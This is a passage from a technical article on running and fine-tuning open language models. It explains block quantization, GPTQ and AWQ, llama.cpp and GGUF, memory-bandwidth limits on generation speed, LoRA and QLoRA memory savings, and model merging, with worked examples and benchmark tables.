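The community did nothing quite like this last stage in 2023. The stage also fits poorly with a strong reading of LIMA's hypothesis, because developers would have little reason to spend so much computation on problem-solving if tuning could teach only a manner of speaking. The earlier stages have changed less. Instruction tuning uses the same loss, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still gives the loss of Rafailov and colleagues as the starting point for later variants.

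*REFINE-AF* (2025) still starts from the original 175 seed tasks, but uses Llama 2 and Mistral 7B instead of a closed model to write the new instructions. Producing 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single A100. Stanford had bought more than three times as many from OpenAI for under $500, which helps explain why imitation data was attractive.

Volunteers still contribute, though more often by judging answers than by writing them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, they pick the better of two answers from anonymous models. Many developers now follow Zephyr in using a language model as the judge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes this for shifting decisions about how a model should behave from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. OpenAssistant's rankings reflected the preferences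 of thousands of volunteers, however unrepresentative, while one company's model made all 64,000 of UltraFeedback's judgments.

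## Running models on laptops and phones

Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so Alpaca and Vicuna needed as much memory as the LLaMA models they came from. At the usual 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B takes up about 13.4 gigabytes, which is more memory than many laptops had free in 2023 and more than almost any phone had in total.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4.5 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B takes up less than 4 gigabytes. It also generates text faster, because a home computer spends most of its time on each token fetching weights from memory. Quantization makes the model less accurate, usually by a little at 4 bits and by much more below 3.

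### Quantizing a block of weights

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. If a program used the same 16 values for a whole model, they would have to be spread far apart to cover a few unusually large weights, and most other weights would round to zero. Block quantization splits the weights into short blocks and sets the spacing separately for each block.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes Q4_0, one of the simplest formats in llama.cpp, the program that brought LLaMA to laptops. The quantizing program takes 32 neighbouring weights and picks a scale, s, for the block. It then replaces each weight w with an integer:

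q = round(w / s), limited to the range from −8 to 7

The file holds the 32 integers at 4 bits each, plus the scale s. When the model runs, the program multiplies each integer q by s to recover an approximate weight. A simple choice for s is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 7.

Suppose the weight with the largest magnitude is −0.070, so s is 0.01. The table shows five of the 32 weights. The last column shows the result if the block also contained a weight of 0.70, which would raise s to 0.1.

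| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Recovered weight with 0.70 in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −0.070 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| 0.034 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.048 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.05 | 0 |

In the ordinary block, rounding changes no weight by more than 0.005, half the scale. The weight of 0.004 rounds to zero in both blocks, but in the block with one large weight, three others round to zero as well. When blocks are short, such an outlier makes rounding less accurate for only the few other weights in its block.

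Short blocks need more scales, which take up space. In Q4_0, the 32 integers in a block take 128 bits and the scale takes 16, a total of 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. For LLaMA-7B that comes to 6.7 billion × 4.5 / 8, or about 3.8 gigabytes. The extra half bit per weight is worth the space. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) shortened the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 in the Pythia family of models. This added about a quarter of a bit per weight and improved accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5.

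Other formats use their bits differently. Q4_1 stores a minimum for each block as well as a scale, which helps when most of a block's weights lie on one side of zero. The newer "K-quants" group weights into blocks of 256, split those into smaller blocks, and quantize many of the scales too. All of these formats keep a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so real files are somewhat larger than the simple calculation gives.

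### Why memory speed limits writing speed

A model like LLaMA uses essentially all of its weights to write each token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to finish one before starting the next. The processor's fast internal caches are far too small to hold billions of weights, so it has to load them from main memory again for every token. According to Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, loading a number on a modern graphics processor usually takes more than 100 times as long as doing arithmetic with it.

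Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

On a machine with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second, LLaMA-7B can generate at most about 26 tokens a second at 4.5 bits per weight (100 / 3.8), and 7.5 at 16 bits. The next table gives the limits for all four LLaMA models.

| Model | Size at 16 bits (GB) | Ceiling at 100 GB/s (tokens per second) | Size at 4.5 bits (GB) | Ceiling at 100 GB/s (tokens per second) |
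|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 14 |
| LLaMA-33B | 65 | 1.5 | 18 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 130 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.7 |

Real speeds come reasonably close to this when the model is large and the conversation short. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer cite a test in which a 175-billion-parameter model ran up to 4.46 times faster with 3-bit weights than with 16-bit weights, compared with the 5.33 times that the reduction in size alone would have allowed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives a similar example of a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, where generating each token requires reading about 40 gigabytes. A MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most just under 14 tokens a second, and the article reports an actual speed of 8 to 12.

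Some of the shortfall comes from unpacking the 4-bit integers and from other arithmetic. Long conversations also slow the model down. For every token so far, the program stores two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Together these lists make up the KV cache. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, each list holds 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token adds 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A full context of 2,048 tokens adds 1.1 gigabytes, which the processor also has to read for every new token, and this lowers the ceiling from 26 tokens a second to about 20. Contexts have since grown far longer, and the Hugging Face article reports that generation slows by 30% to 50% on recent MacBooks once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

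The formula applies to a single user. A company serving thousands of people can fetch each weight once and use it for many conversations at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer estimate that this begins at around 60 simultaneous sequences on an Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 3090, and 200 on its successor, the RTX 4090. The program can also process many of a prompt's tokens each time it reads the weights, because all of them are available from the start, unlike the tokens of an answer.

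Speculative decoding uses the same trick to generate text. A small model, or an extra part of the main one, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass over its weights, so each correct guess saves a pass. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese software company, reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.4 times from a version of this method that had become practical by July 2026.

### GPTQ and AWQ

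Rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value keeps the errors in the weights small, but the model's performance depends on the errors in each layer's output. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so errors in different weights can cancel out, which GPTQ takes advantage of. AWQ uses the fact that an error does more harm in a weight that usually multiplies a large input. Both methods run sample text through the model to measure each layer's inputs.

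Frantar and colleagues introduced GPTQ in 2022. The method is designed to keep the total squared error in a layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖², small, where W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ is the quantized weights and X is the sample inputs. It rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights after each rounding to make up for the error.

If two weights are both 0.034, the scale is 0.01, and their inputs are nearly always equal, ordinary rounding turns both weights into 0.03, so together they contribute 0.06 times the input instead of 0.068. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.03 and adds the missing 0.004 to the second, which becomes 0.038 and rounds to 0.04. The total is now 0.07, which reduces the error from 0.008 to 0.002. The second weight is less accurate than with ordinary rounding, but the output is more accurate. If the inputs were unrelated, changing the second weight could not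 correct the first one's error, so GPTQ would not adjust it.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) appeared in 2023. It finds the weights that multiply large inputs and enlarges them before rounding, then shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor to keep the product the same. For example, when rounding to the nearest 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03, an error of 0.004. If the weight is first doubled to 0.068, it rounds to 0.07, and halving the input gives an effective weight of 0.035, an error of 0.001. The average gain is smaller, since doubling a weight only halves the typical rounding error. Enlarging a weight too much would make it the largest in its block and raise the scale for all its neighbours, so AWQ searches for the factor that gives the smallest overall error.

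These methods help most when each weight has few bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared 2-bit GPTQ with ordinary rounding to 3-bit numbers, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. With blocks of 64 weights, GPTQ reached 9.18 and ordinary rounding 9.99, even though GPTQ used one bit fewer per weight. With blocks of 1,024, both did worse, at 11.84 and 13.26, so short blocks still mattered with GPTQ. GPTQ also takes longer to apply, up to several hours for a large model, and needs sample text, which ordinary rounding does not.

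### How much quality a model loses

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer studied how to make the best use of a fixed amount of memory. A 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up the same space as a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, and it is not obvious which is better. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from several families, ranging from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on four tests of language and common sense.

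For the same total number of bits, larger models at 4 bits per parameter nearly always performed best. Reducing precision from 16 bits to as few as 4 improved performance when the saved bits were used for more parameters. At 3 bits the pattern reversed, and the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than guessing. Only the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM did slightly better at 3 bits, by a margin too small to be significant.

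The rule is for choosing a model to fit a given amount of memory. Storing weights at 4 bits can still lose accuracy, so someone with memory to spare may do better with more bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer give the example of a 48-gigabyte graphics card, which can hold a 66-billion-parameter model at 5 bits but not a 175-billion-parameter model, even at 4. They tested models from before LLaMA, the largest of which had seen only about as much text for their size as GPT-3 had. Later models trained on much more text may have less redundancy in their weights.

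Kurt tested the instruction-tuned version of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the 16-bit version with three of llama.cpp's "3-bit" formats. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, HellaSwag and MMLU are the multiple-choice tests described earlier, and the average also includes tests of instruction following and truthfulness. The sizes and bits per weight are calculated from the reductions in file size that Kurt reports.

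| Format | Size (GB) | Bits per weight in the file | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 | 16 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 | 3.6 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 4.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 7.81 |

These results are much better than the near-random scores of 2022, but the label "3-bit" understates the size of the files. The largest of the three averages 4.3 bits per weight, close to the 4.5 of the original 4-bit format, because it also has to store scales and stores some parts of the model with more bits.

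The damage also depends heavily on the test. The smallest format lost more than 9 points on GSM8K but less than 1 on HellaSwag. This is likely because a mathematics solution takes many tokens and one wrong step can spoil the answer, whereas in HellaSwag the model only has to pick the most plausible ending. HellaSwag was one of the four tests that Dettmers and Zettlemoyer used, so their study may have understated the effect of quantization on longer tasks. Kurt cites other research that found very low precision especially risky for multi-step reasoning.

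The Hugging Face article estimates that ordinary 4-bit versions of recent models lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Good local models scored between 30 and 50 on the index in 2026. Since May 2023, researchers have also used 4-bit weights for fine-tuning, with a method called QLoRA.

### llama.cpp and GGUF

Meta's code for LLaMA relied on PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, and required Nvidia hardware. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which was written in C and C++, needed no other libraries, and could run on an ordinary processor. Its stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. Gerganov wrote in the original description that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. He had already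 written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and had been working since September 2022 on GGML, a library for the arithmetic that such programs need.

In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7B model on a laptop the same night and the 13B model the next morning. The files took up 4 gigabytes and just under 8 gigabytes, respectively. Willison had expected to wait several more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware.

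Within days, people reported running the models on smaller devices. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko posted that the 7B model was running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. It took about 10 seconds per token, so an 80-token answer, or about 60 words, would have taken over 13 minutes. On 13 March, Anish Thite ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. By the next day, someone had reached 1 second per token on an older Pixel 5, according to an update to Willison (2023), *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

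These figures come from social media posts and were not measured under controlled conditions. They reflect the state of the software more than the capability of the devices. A day later, an older phone ran 26 times faster than a newer one had, so the gain can't have come from better hardware. On the Raspberry Pi, 10 seconds per token corresponds to reading about 0.4 gigabytes a second, far slower than its memory allows. The weights would have nearly filled that memory, so the Pi probably had to keep fetching some of them from storage.

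Programmers soon added support for graphics processors and for many models other than LLaMA. The project had to keep changing its early file formats to accommodate these additions, which left users with files that newer versions could not read. In August 2023 the project introduced GGUF, a format that stores the weights in a single file with a description of the model, including its type, its vocabulary of tokens and the length of text it can handle. A program can use the description to configure itself, and developers can add new entries without making old files useless.

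GGUF also supports memory mapping, which lets the operating system load each part of a file from disk when a program first uses it. Users can try a model by downloading one file and running it. Volunteers converted popular models, including uncensored ones, to GGUF at several levels of precision. Applications such as Ollama and LM Studio gave llama.cpp a simpler interface.

Gerganov and a community of contributors still maintain llama.cpp and GGML. His company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed the move because Hugging Face already maintains Transformers, the library that most developers use when they release a new model. The two teams plan to make models defined in Transformers easier to run in llama.cpp, where new models have often not worked until a volunteer added support. The project released version 1.1.0 in November 2026.

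### Energy per token

A model that fits on a small device may still drain its battery. *LLMPi* (2025) measured the energy a Raspberry Pi used to produce each token. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters used 0.83 joules per token at 16 bits and 0.19 at 2 bits. For Gemma 2B, a Google model about twice as large, energy use fell from 1.9 joules per token to 0.47. Both reductions were about fourfold, while the number of bits per weight fell eightfold, so part of the energy goes to work that quantization does not reduce. The loss of quality at 2 bits can be severe.

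*Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured energy use of 0.43 to 1.96 joules per token on the newer Raspberry Pi 5. It tested a 1.5-billion-parameter text model and a 2-billion-parameter model that also accepts images, using both the main processor and an add-on AI chip. At 1 joule per token, a 15-watt-hour battery, roughly what a phone has, would last for 54,000 tokens if it powered nothing else. A phone's processor may be more or less efficient than a Raspberry Pi's.

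*LLMPi* counted only the tokens a model writes, but the model also has to read its prompt. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) compared four models on phones. For three of them, including the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each prompt token took 3 to 6 times as much energy as a token of the answer. By the argument from memory bandwidth, reading should take less energy per token than writing, because the processor can use each weight for many prompt tokens at once. Only Gemma 2 2B followed that pattern. For the other three, summarizing a long document on a phone could use much more energy than the short answer suggests.

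### What runs on consumer hardware in 2026

A graphics card's memory has to hold the model's weights, the KV cache and some working space. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated memory use on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes. It set aside about 7 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 for overhead, leaving about 15 for the weights. That is enough for 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, a typical size for 4-bit files. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and can hold about 40 billion parameters.

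Several models released in 2026 fit within those limits. The sizes in the table and the scores on the Artificial Analysis index come from the Hugging Face article. The sizes are for 4-bit files, but the scores are for the full-precision versions.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits (GB) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 | 46 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion, about 3 billion used per token | 19 | 43 |
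| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 17 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion, about 4 billion used per token | 14 | 31 |

Two of these are mixtures of experts, like Mixtral, so they read only a small share of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B reads about 1.6 gigabytes per token, so a laptop with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second could in theory generate 60 tokens a second. The dense Qwen3.6 27B would be limited to fewer than 7. In practice the advantage is smaller. By the same calculation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B could reach almost 200 tokens a second on the MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second, but the Hugging Face article reports 40 to 60. When a model reads so little for each token, overhead that the formula ignores takes up most of the time.

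Mixture-of-experts models suit laptops whose processor and graphics share a large pool of memory. These laptops have more memory available for a model than a gaming graphics card does, but they read it more slowly. Classmethod found that by July 2026 nearly all new models for local use were mixtures of experts, and that developers had begun to supply 4-bit versions instead of leaving quantization to users. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format, so people who run it at home have the same weights as those who use a hosted copy.

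On a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the best score of any model that fitted rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The maximum memory did not change, and bandwidth grew by only about half. The Hugging Face article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index does not mean a model is twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The top model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only when most of its 284 billion parameters are compressed to about 2 bits each. Its score of 47 is for the full-precision version, and compression could easily erase its one-point lead over Qwen3.6 27B.

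Phones run smaller models. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, a blog post from 2026, describes a small version of Gemma 4 that works on a phone in airplane mode and handles 128,000 tokens of context. It can also reason before answering and call other software. LLaMA, which took 26 seconds to produce a token for some users in March 2023, could do neither.

### How far such models trail the frontier

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the best models of any kind. For each of four measures, its researchers fitted one trend line to the leading small open-weight models and another to the frontier models, then calculated the average time lag between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), and 12.4 months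 in the ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use may be wider than benchmark scores suggest. The longer lag in people's votes fits with this warning. The estimate also assumes that people run the models at 4 bits, but many of the scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision versions, so the small models look slightly better than they would be on a graphics card at 4 bits.

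Long answers are a bigger problem. Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens for one request, and Epoch AI calculates that the KV cache would then need about 16 gigabytes instead of 7. That would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card, although there are ways to shrink the cache.

The estimate dates from 15 August 2025 and is still the latest for consumer hardware listed in *Open-weight models*, an index of Epoch AI's research that runs to late 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size, including those that need a rack of data-centre processors, lagged by four months on average. It based that estimate on a different measure, its own capabilities index, so the difference between the two estimates is only a rough guide to how much a person gives up by using a single card.

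## Fine-tuning on a single graphics card

A graphics card that can run a model often doesn't have enough memory to fine-tune it. LLaMA-7B takes up 13.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but ordinary fine-tuning needs about 107 gigabytes. The Stanford group trained Alpaca on eight data-centre processors with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Two methods made fine-tuning possible on a single card. LoRA, from 2021, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA, from May 2023, also compresses the original weights to 4 bits each.

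### Where the memory goes

For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, a number that gives the direction to move the weight and how strongly the loss will respond. Adam, the usual update rule, keeps two running averages per weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. These averages and a more precise copy of the weights make up the optimizer state. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the standard count, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses.

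| What the program stores | Bytes per parameter | LLaMA-7B (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 13.4 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 13.4 |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 26.8 |
| Average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 26.8 |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 26.8 |
| Total | 16 | 107.2 |

The second copy of the weights is needed because fine-tuning changes each weight in tiny steps. In a common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged after rounding, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. The 32-bit copy is precise enough for these small updates to accumulate.

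The total leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the program saves from each layer to compute the gradients. With activations included, GPT-2, a 2019 model, was too big to train on a 32-gigabyte card, even though its 1.5 billion weights fill only 3 gigabytes.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers x into a list of outputs Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

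output = Wx + (α / r) · BAx

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r. Here r is the rank, and the constant α scales the addition. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns each of them into a fixed pattern across the output. Together, A and B are called an adapter. At rank 8, the adapter can respond to only eight features of the input at that point in the model. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

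W contains 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. At rank 8, A and B together contain 2 × 8 × 4,096, or 65,536, about 0.39% as many. Adapters of this rank on all the large matrices in LLaMA-7B's layers contain about 20 million numbers. At 16 bytes each, they need 0.32 gigabytes. The frozen weights need only their original 13.4 gigabytes, because the program keeps no gradients or optimizer state for them. Excluding activations, total memory falls from 107 gigabytes to less than 14.

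Hu and colleagues reported a similar memory saving on GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of the weights alone. Training also sped up from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per processor. After training, the user can compute W + BA and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

### How much a low rank can learn

Every row of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of a single row, so a low rank severely limits the changes that LoRA can make. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs only such limited changes. Earlier research had found that models could learn new tasks almost as well when training could move the weights in only a small number of directions. In the GPT-3 experiments by Hu and colleagues, a rank of one or two was enough, although the matrices had 12,288 rows. This fits with LIMA's finding that a thousand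 examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant, since learning so little should require only a small change to the weights.

LoRA's limits became clear on harder subjects. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. Some runs used instruction data, and others continued pretraining on billions of tokens of raw text. The table gives the best scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the code runs and on GSM8K for the mathematics runs.

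| Training material | Tokens in the dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 20 billion | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Raw mathematical web pages | 14.7 billion | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million | 64.2 | 63.4 |

Rank 256 is far higher than most people use. On the programming questions, rank 64 scored 41.7 and rank 16 scored only 35.8. Lower ranks reduced scores less in mathematics, where rank 64 scored 62.4. On a general instruction dataset, low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

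LoRA also did less damage to the model's existing abilities. After training on programming questions, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 41.4 with full fine-tuning and 50.9 with LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 did about equal damage.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. The company tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, testing a range of learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each. On small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, as long as the adapters covered all the layers. Many users had followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones. Those matrices hold less than half of the weights,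 and adapting them alone gave worse results even when the number of trained parameters was the same.

Thinking Machines explains the remaining gap by storage capacity. Networks can hold about 2 bits per parameter, according to research it cites, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. Rank-256 adapters on Llama 2 7B have about 640 million parameters, enough for 1.3 billion bits but far too few for 20 billion tokens of raw code, so Biderman and colleagues' results on raw text fit the theory. Their results from training on programming questions fit less well. A rank-64 adapter should hold about 320 million bits, four times what 73 million tokens could require, yet it trailed by 8 points. Capacity therefore can't fully explain the gap, though the two studies also measured different things. Thinking Machines mostly compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues scored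 the programs that the models wrote.

Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, which developers now add after instruction tuning. Each attempt at a problem tells the model only whether the answer was right, which is roughly one bit of information. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, enough to store that much information.

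The claim that LoRA forgets less is also disputed. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, confirmed it for single tasks, even when the two methods scored equally on the new task. But LoRA had added strong new directions to the weight matrices, unlike any in the original model, and shrinking them restored much of the lost ability with little harm to the new skill. When they trained models on several tasks in sequence, these directions accumulated, and LoRA tended to forget more than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes Biderman and colleagues' 2024 result to their learning rate. They had used the rate that was best for learning, and the newer paper reproduces their finding at that rate. With a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and in experiments on GPT-2 it generally offered the better trade-off.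 However, full fine-tuning of a 7B model usually isn't possible on one card.

### QLoRA

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up nearly all the memory. They don't change during training, so they can be stored less precisely. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored them at 4 bits and kept the adapters at 16. Whenever a layer is needed, the program unpacks its weights to 16 bits, does the calculation and passes the gradients back through the layer to the adapters. Three techniques made this work on a single card.

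The first is a 4-bit number format called NormalFloat. A trained model's weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so if the format's sixteen values were evenly spaced, most weights would be rounded to the few in the middle and the outer ones would rarely be used. NormalFloat spaces its values more closely near zero and farther apart at the edges, so that each should represent about the same number of weights. Average perplexity across models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters was 27.4 with NormalFloat and 34.3 with ordinary 4-bit integers.

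The second reduces the memory used by the scales. QLoRA quantizes weights in blocks of 64, and a 32-bit scale for each block would add half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues also quantized the scales to 8 bits each, with one 32-bit number for every 256 scales. This cuts the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or 0.127 bits per weight, which saves 3 gigabytes in a 65-billion-parameter model.

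The third prevents crashes from brief peaks in memory use, which occur when the program processes an unusually long training example. If the card runs out of memory, the program moves some of the optimizer state to the computer's main memory and fetches it back for the next update. This caused no slowdown with 65B models and 16 examples at a time, but Dettmers and colleagues did not measure the speed when long examples are common.

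Another known technique saved memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed. For a 7B model trained on one example at a time, this cut the largest part of activation memory from 567 megabytes to 18. The 4-bit weights took 5,048 megabytes and the adapters only 26, so people could put adapters on every layer with very little extra memory.

With these techniques, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on one 48-gigabyte card in 24 hours. They estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would need more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. The 16-byte count gives 1,040 gigabytes. Fine-tuning the 33B model took less than 12 hours on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The resulting chatbots, called Guanaco, attracted attention because Dettmers and colleagues claimed that the largest nearly matched ChatGPT.

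"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" claims that QLoRA loses nothing compared with full fine-tuning, but this has less support above 3 billion parameters. The main comparison with full fine-tuning stopped at that size because larger models needed more hardware than the researchers had. From 7B to 65B, the paper compares QLoRA mostly with 16-bit LoRA, and the average MMLU scores were practically equal, at 53.1 and 53.0. This is good evidence that 4-bit storage does little harm during adapter training, but it doesn't show how much performance is lost on demanding material such as code by training adapters instead of the full model.

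### Sharing adapters

Each fully fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B adds 13.4 gigabytes to store and upload, while a rank-8 adapter takes about 40 megabytes at 16 bits. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the attention matrices at rank 4. A hundred versions of the model would then need 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

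Dettmers and colleagues released 32 adapters, covering four sizes of LLaMA and eight datasets. Stored as complete 16-bit models, they would have taken up nearly 1.9 terabytes. Someone who already had the four base models could download any of the adapters in minutes, compare them, or resume their training. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, but it contains none of that model's weights, which mattered while Meta was trying to stop the distribution of LLaMA.

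Small adapter files also make it cheap to offer many variants of a model. Thinking Machines notes that a server can hold one base model and many adapters in memory and answer requests for different variants in the same batch.

### Merging models

People can also combine finished models without any training. In the simplest version, called task arithmetic, a program subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back to the base:

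merged = W₀ + λ · [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

where λ sets the strength of the combined change. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a medical version and 0.49 in a conversational one, the differences are +0.03 and −0.01, and with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.52. The models need the same architecture and, for simple methods like this, a common base, since unrelated models may use the same position in a matrix for entirely different purposes.

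*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the company Arcee's free program for merging models, which people had used to make thousands of models. The program loads only the matrices it is working on, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics card. Some users stacked layers from several models into a larger one, such as Goliath-120b.

As a demonstration, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama 2, with Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

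| Model | US medical licensing questions | MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 35.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Linear mix of the two | 39.1 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 36.4 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The linear mix scored higher than both parent models on all three tests. DARE-TIES, a more elaborate method that drops some of the weight differences and is meant to resolve conflicts among the rest, scored lower than the chat model on two of them.

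Arcee chose a pair of models with complementary strengths. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) came closer to what hobbyists do. They took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, merged random selections of them, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base model and all the models merged into it, and the average gain was generally below 1%. Merging can combine two known skills in one model, but merging whatever is available adds little. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, still list uses in specialised fields, multi-task models and safety training, where avoiding another training run is itself a benefit.

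### The cost of a run in 2026

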